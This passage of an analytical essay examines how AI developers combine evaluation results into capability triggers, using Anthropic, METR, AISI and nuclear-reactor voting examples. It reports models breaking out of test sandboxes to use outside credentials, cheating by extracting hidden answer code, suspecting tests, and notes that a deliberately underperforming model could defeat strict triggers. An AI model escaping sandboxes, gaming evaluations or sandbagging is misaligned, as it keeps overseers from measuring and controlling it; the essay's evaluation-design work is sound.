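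The previous day's verdict covered only Mythos 5.2, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other. The blogger still rejects that verdict, arguing that, given METR's estimate, no one can be confident the model falls short. METR's estimate was for a later internal model, but the blogger considers the two models reasonably close in ability.

The consequences of the new verdict are less clear. Anthropic's plans at this threshold include recording all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for threats from human and AI insiders. It also plans to publish risk reports on this work and have at least one outside expert review them. The policy requires a full outside review when a significantly redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming such a model, so this requirement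 may not apply yet, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review regardless.

Anthropic's promise to delay development has conditions too. It applies if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk. The company said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. It was also considering a policy change to keep humans in control of developing new models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

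### Evidence that no test was designed to produce

In September Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in which models had misbehaved during cyber evaluations. Those evaluations were not designed to measure alignment, so a rule that counted only alignment tests would have excluded this evidence. This is probably the best argument for leaving the final verdict to judgement.

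Two months later, the results of planned tests were much better. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that a model is not supposed to leave. In most of them, the model could complete the task only by leaving. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

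Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. The lower figure could mean that the model behaves better in general, or only when it suspects a test. If the second is true, every test of this kind errs in the same direction, and adding more won't correct the error. Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, but it still judged the risk low. It also relies on reviews of how its staff use the model and on studies of the model's internal workings.

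Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) combines such evidence in a written argument. It claims that severe misalignment which affects everything a model does, and which Anthropic has failed to notice, is "very unlikely". It also claims that if such misalignment did exist, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is the chance of such misalignment multiplied by the chance that prevention fails. Chances of 1% and 25% give 0.25%, while 5% and 40% give 2%. Both pairs fit the report's wording, but the second result is eight times the first, and a reader can't tell from the argument alone which of them "low" refers to.

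### How much outsiders can check

Most of this evidence comes from the companies whose models are being judged. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, notes that Anthropic's risk reports make the company more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them, writes up the results and announces the conclusion, so it is less independent of the models it judges than an examination board is of its candidates.

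METR's work is the main exception. It takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access to their models, and it reached its own conclusions from internal data. But Anthropic redacted parts of METR's findings. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help others go faster. Zinner points out that the missing material includes forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence the 10 November verdict depended on.

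There are also too few decisions to estimate how often developers get them wrong. Ten correct verdicts in a row would still be consistent with an error rate as high as 26%. The published cases aren't a random sample either, because developers write most about models that came close to a threshold. A dangerous model that did badly on every test would attract little attention.

Developers may never learn that a verdict was wrong. After a false alarm, the safeguards stay in place and nobody sees that the model would have been harmless without them, just as nobody sees how a rejected doctor would have treated patients. People discover a missed alarm only if someone uses the model to cause harm and investigators can trace the harm to it. The pace of AI research is easier to check afterwards, because later benchmark results show when it changed. On 2 November Anthropic added to its prospectus that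 it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

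## When an AI trigger should need one result or several

AI developers mostly don't specify how many positive evaluations it takes to reach a capability threshold. The best number depends on how the evaluations relate to the harm.

| What the evaluations cover | Example | Suitable trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Separate harms | Biology and cyber | Any one domain |
| One ability, measured several times | Three sets of similar hacking tasks | An average or a majority |
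| Steps that one harm requires | Entering a network, then taking it over | Every step that nobody else can supply |

### Separate harms

A positive result in one domain should be enough to require that domain's safeguards, since weakness in cyber doesn't offset strength in biology. But domains that seem separate can contribute to the same harm. A model that tried to escape its developer's control might use cyber skills to break into other computers, then use AI research skills to improve the copies of itself running there. Because the two abilities can combine in this way, a model could be dangerous without reaching the threshold for either.

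If a trigger in any one domain is enough for action, the rule within each domain also needs to be stricter. Suppose a developer runs three evaluations in each of three domains, and each evaluation independently gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless models. If one positive result sets off a domain's trigger, 61% of harmless models will set off at least one. If each domain needs two positive results out of three, only 8% will.

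### Three evaluations of one ability

Suppose a single domain has three evaluations that all measure the same ability. Each detects 80% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. The k-of-n formula gives the first two columns of results below. The other columns assume that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and express losses in units of one false alarm.

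| Positive results needed | Dangerous models detected | Harmless models flagged | Missed alarms | False alarms | Cost if a miss is 5 times as bad | Cost if a miss is 50 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.2% | 27.1% | 0.8 | 244 | 248 | 284 |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 2.8% | 10.4 | 25 | 77 | 545 |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.1% | 48.8 | 1 | 245 | 2,441 |

The two-of-three rule does the least harm overall when a missed alarm is 5 times as bad as a false alarm, and the any-one rule does the least when it is 50 times as bad. Compared with two-of-three, the any-one rule prevents 9.6 missed alarms but adds 219 false alarms, so it is better only when a missed alarm is more than about 23 times as bad as a false one. Requiring all three results is best only if a missed alarm is less than about two-thirds as bad as a false one, and few people would accept that weighting when the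 alarm is for help with a weapon.

The switching point depends heavily on what share of models are dangerous. It rises to about 250 if only 1% are, and falls to about 2.5 if half are. A developer could therefore reasonably require two positive results before acting on a small model that is well behind its best one, but only one for its most capable model.

Counting positive results also ignores how far each score is from the alarm level, which averaging the three scores reflects. If scores follow bell curves with the same spread for dangerous and harmless models, an average with a false-alarm rate of 2.8% detects 96% of dangerous models, compared with 90% for two-of-three. The developer can also adjust the alarm level to how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With the best level for each case, averaging gives a loss of about 44 when a miss is 5 times as bad and 129 when it is 50 times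 as bad, much less than any of the counting rules.

Counting positive results also works less well when one evaluation is too easy or too hard. If nearly every new model tests positive on one evaluation, a two-of-three rule needs only one more positive result from the other two. It then detects 96% of dangerous models but flags 19% of harmless ones. If no model can yet do the tasks in one evaluation, the rule needs positive results on both of the others, and detection falls to 64%.

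AI evaluations can become too easy within months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, uses a set of short hacking tasks to track progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Those tasks can no longer show whether a newer model is better.

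### How closely AI scores agree

Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, and models that do well on one usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. A rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the models. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

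These correlations are higher than those for people. Human scores on different cognitive tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one dominant dimension, general capability, behind the results of 39 benchmarks. Some of the remaining variation falls along a smaller dimension, named after Anthropic's Claude models.

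Some of the correlations between benchmarks are uncertain because the two benchmarks have only five models in common. With five models and no real relationship, a rank correlation of 0.7 or more would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Epoch AI also warns that the range of release dates affects the correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and a 2025 model would outscore a 2019 model on almost any test.

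Suppose two skills both improve steadily over time but are otherwise unrelated. If scores on them correlate at 0.8 among models from a four-year period, they would correlate at only about 0.2 among models from a single year. A developer deciding about its newest model mostly wants to compare it with other recent ones, so the published correlations probably overstate how well a result in one domain predicts a result in another.

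Even with a true correlation of 0.7, slightly fewer than half of the models in the top tenth on one test would also be in the top tenth on the other, if scores follow bell curves. A strong cyber result is therefore a good reason to test biology soon, but it would be unwise to skip biology because a cyber result was ordinary. Similarly, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, can help a developer decide which models to test thoroughly, but it is a poor trigger for any particular domain.

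### Evaluations that make the same mistake

The correlations above are calculated across models of very different ability, so they mostly reflect differences in ability, which correspond to true scores. The rates in the table of trigger rules depend instead on whether the evaluations tend to miss the same dangerous models. If the three results always agree, all three rules detect 80% of dangerous models and flag 10% of harmless ones.

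Shared testing faults can bring results close to this. An evaluation measures only what a model does under particular conditions. These include how much computation it may use and the *scaffold*, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. If a developer uses the same weak scaffold for every evaluation, all the scores fall together.

AISI deliberately accepts a fault of this kind in its short hacking tasks. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words that the model reads or writes) per task and uses a simple scaffold, so that models from different years can be compared. AISI says that this artificially lowers success rates. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens in longer simulated attacks improved performance by up to 59%. A low limit is fine for measuring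 a trend, but three evaluations with the same low limit could all miss the same dangerous model.

Suppose a shared fault makes all three evaluations miss the same 10% of dangerous models. Each evaluation still detects 80% of dangerous models overall, so it must detect about 89% of the rest.

| Positive results needed | Detected with independent misses | Detected with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
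| Any one | 99.2% | 89.9% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| All three | 51.2% | 63.2% |

The any-one rule loses most of its advantage and still produces as many false alarms as before. With 10% of models dangerous, a missed alarm now has to be about 74 times as bad as a false alarm before the any-one rule is better than the two-of-three rule. The all-three rule does better than before because the same number of misses is concentrated in fewer models.

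No rule in the table can detect more than 90% of dangerous models while the fault exists, and adding a fourth evaluation with the same fault wouldn't change that. Repeating one evaluation with a stronger scaffold and a larger budget would be better. A shared fault can also cause false alarms on several tests at once, for instance if their answers have leaked into a model's training data.

### Trials that count only the whole sequence

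A harm often requires a series of steps, but testing only whether people or models complete all of them can hide a lot of ability. The best example from biology is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

In a study in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had access to a laboratory for eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet. Half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and the rest could not use AI. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

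| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI didn't improve the main outcome, but only nine people completed the core tasks, and someone who narrowly failed the last one counted the same as someone who never started. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The AI group also successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

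Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so AI may have made no difference or slightly reduced success. They chose this analysis after the trial, because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance.

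The main result is weak evidence too. Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the group without AI to complete the core tasks. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completion. A trigger that required a significant difference on the full sequence would probably not have fired even if AI had been quite helpful.

DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, says AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. This is compatible with the trial, since AI could help people with single procedures without helping many of them finish a long sequence. The trial also tested models that are now more than a year old. These models gave participants many wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues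 say newer tools make fewer such errors, so they advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### A 32-step attack

AISI has the same problem in cyber testing but reports both partial and complete success. It built a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for models to attack, in which a full takeover requires 32 steps. The figures below come from the paper on multi-step attacks and from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

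| Model | Token limit | Average steps completed | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

A trigger based on complete takeovers would have shown no change between August 2024 and February 2026, although the average number of steps rose almost sixfold at the same token limit. Two months later, the success rate was 30%. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

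Gradual progress tends to look sudden when every step has to succeed. If each of the 32 steps succeeds independently with the same probability, the chance of completing all of them is:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model that succeeds at 90% of steps rarely completes the full sequence in one try, so it seems almost harmless. But an attacker who can start again after each failure has about a 30% chance of completing it at least once in ten tries, unless the earlier failures alert the defenders.

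By contrast, the average number of steps completed can make a model look closer to success than it is. The best run in AISI's earlier paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. The later steps were harder, so a useful trigger would depend on which steps a model can complete as well as how many.

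### Who supplies the missing step

A trigger that requires the model to complete every step makes sense if the model would have to cause the harm alone. But people may use the model for the steps they find hard and do the rest themselves. For cyberattacks, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) distinguishes between a model that helps a person ("uplift") and one that carries out the attack itself ("autonomy").

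The trigger should include only the steps that likely attackers couldn't otherwise manage. If criminals can easily buy stolen passwords, a model that can't get into a network but can take it over once inside is still very dangerous. The developer should remove the break-in step from its list instead of treating the model's failure there as reassuring. Because different attackers lack different skills, a trigger for hobbyists should require fewer steps than one for expert teams.

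AISI's cyber ranges already work this way, since they begin once the attacker has access to the network. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in, and it went further than AISI had planned. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra all 11.

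A mistake in the network setup allowed the models to reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. The test was meant to cover both entry and takeover, but it mostly covered takeover as a result. AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network separately, which would show whether the models can also break in from outside.

The result also doesn't cover the step of evading human defenders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team to respond to the attack. The models' safeguards were also off. The result still isn't reassuring, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost only $168. An attacker who already had access and faced no alert defenders could afford many attempts with an unguarded model of this quality.

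A trigger that requires every step needs a test for each one, and some tests may not exist. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) divides attacks into seven steps and describes the benchmarks for steps three to seven as severely limited. AISI's ranges have since filled part of this gap. If a step still has no test, the developer must decide whether to assume the model can do it. Assuming it can't would keep the trigger from ever firing.

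Requiring a positive result on every test misses many dangerous models, even when each step has its own test. If five independent tests each detect the relevant ability 80% of the time, all five will be positive for only 33% of the models that can do every step. Lord's result about observed scores implies that the best trigger for a harm that requires every ability may not require a clearly positive result on every test. The developer could set a lower alarm level for each step. If each test then detected the ability 95% of the time, the trigger would detect 77% of these models, with more false alarms.

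Results can also vary a lot between runs of the same test. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), a set of simulated attacks, reported high variation between runs and found the tested models far from reliable at complete attacks. A model may fail at one step in the first run and at a different step in the second, so its best result for each step over several runs is a better guide than a single run to what a persistent attacker could do.

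### One model with three scores

How testers score a single evaluation can matter as much as the rule for combining several. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

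| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Suppose a developer set a trigger at 40 hours, a normal working week. It would not fire if cheating counted as failure, which is METR's standard practice, but it would fire under either of the other two treatments. All three estimates come from the same runs, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest.

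Before seeing the results, a developer should decide how to count attempts in which the model cheats. The right choice depends on the domain. A model that finds the answer key to an AI research task has not shown that it can do the research. But finding hidden files and getting around restrictions are useful skills for an attacker, so the same attempt could count as a failure for the AI research threshold and as evidence of ability for the cyber threshold.

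METR didn't consider any of the three values robust. It still judged that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, because other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. This judgement relied partly on scores OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

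METR also observed that the model reasoned about its evaluation environment. Triggers that require every result are the most vulnerable to a model that deliberately underperforms, because it only has to fail one evaluation to keep them from firing.

### Voting in nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers have long used rules between any-one and all-of. A reactor protection system shuts a reactor down when its sensors detect dangerous conditions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published an analysis of the system in Westinghouse reactors by Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998), in *Reliability Study*, which lists the signals needed for a shutdown. Here are three of them for a reactor with four cooling loops:

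| Danger | Sensors that must agree |
|---|---|
| Nuclear reaction too strong during start-up | 1 of 2 |
| Pressure in the cooling system too high | 2 of 4 |
| Coolant flow too low | 2 of 3 in any one loop |

With two-of-four voting, one broken sensor that wrongly signals danger can't shut the reactor down, and one or two that fail to signal can't prevent a shutdown. Across different dangers, one is enough for a shutdown. *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two reactors planned in Texas, says the system shuts the reactor down when "any one or more" of the listed conditions occur, so a normal coolant flow doesn't offset high pressure.

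The same arrangement would suit AI triggers quite well. With a fourth independent evaluation as good as the other three, a two-of-four rule would detect 97.3% of dangerous models and flag 5.2% of harmless ones. At the earlier base rate of 10%, its total loss is 61 when a miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm and 183 when it is 50 times as bad. In both cases, this is lower than the loss from any three-evaluation counting rule. Any-one-of-three has a lower loss only when a miss is more than about 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

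Voting doesn't protect against shared faults in reactors either. Eide and colleagues estimated that the automatic system would fail about once in every 45,000 times a reactor needed it. About 95% of that risk came from *common-cause failures*, in which similar parts fail together for the same reason. The largest contributor was the failure of two electronic cards, one in each half of the system. In 1989, maintenance work disabled both cards in one reactor while it was shut down.

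The estimated risk fell by about 75% when Eide and colleagues allowed for an operator pressing the manual shutdown switch, mainly because the switch's signal bypasses those two cards. AI developers should likewise look for evidence that doesn't depend on the same software and testers, such as an outside evaluation or incidents in real use. But AI evaluations are much harder to check than sensors. Engineers can test a pressure sensor against a known pressure, while no developer has a set of models it knows to be dangerous.

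### Too many alarms

The most practical objection to sensitive triggers is that people stop taking them seriously. If staff have delayed several releases over false alarms, they may look for reasons to dismiss the next one or push for a higher alarm level. In the earlier example, 71% of the any-one rule's alarms are false, compared with 22% for the two-of-three rule.

Engineers worry about false alarms even where missing a real one could be catastrophic. The Idaho National Laboratory's *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* lists unnecessary shutdowns by reactor protection systems among the problems nuclear plants should reduce. This is evidence that false alarms are expensive, but it doesn't show that they make people ignore real ones. Little is known about how AI developers respond to repeated false alarms.

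If a developer acts on every alarm from a two-of-three rule but randomly ignores more than 10% of those from an any-one rule, the any-one rule loses its advantage and catches fewer dangerous models. A developer that knows its managers will override alarms might do better to choose the less sensitive two-of-three rule and follow it strictly.

It is usually better to keep the first response to an alarm small. One positive result could lead to a fuller assessment, as in Google DeepMind's policy, and full safeguards could follow only if that assessment is also positive. If the fuller assessment detects 95% of dangerous models and flags 10% of harmless ones, the two stages together detect 94% and flag 2.7%. Both figures are better than those for two-of-three, though the developer must run about 340 fuller assessments per 1,000 models. The calculation assumes that the second stage makes independent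 errors, so the developer shouldn't repeat the same tests with the same scaffold. It also assumes that the developer keeps the model behind temporary safeguards until the result is in, because a second test offers little protection if the model is already in use.
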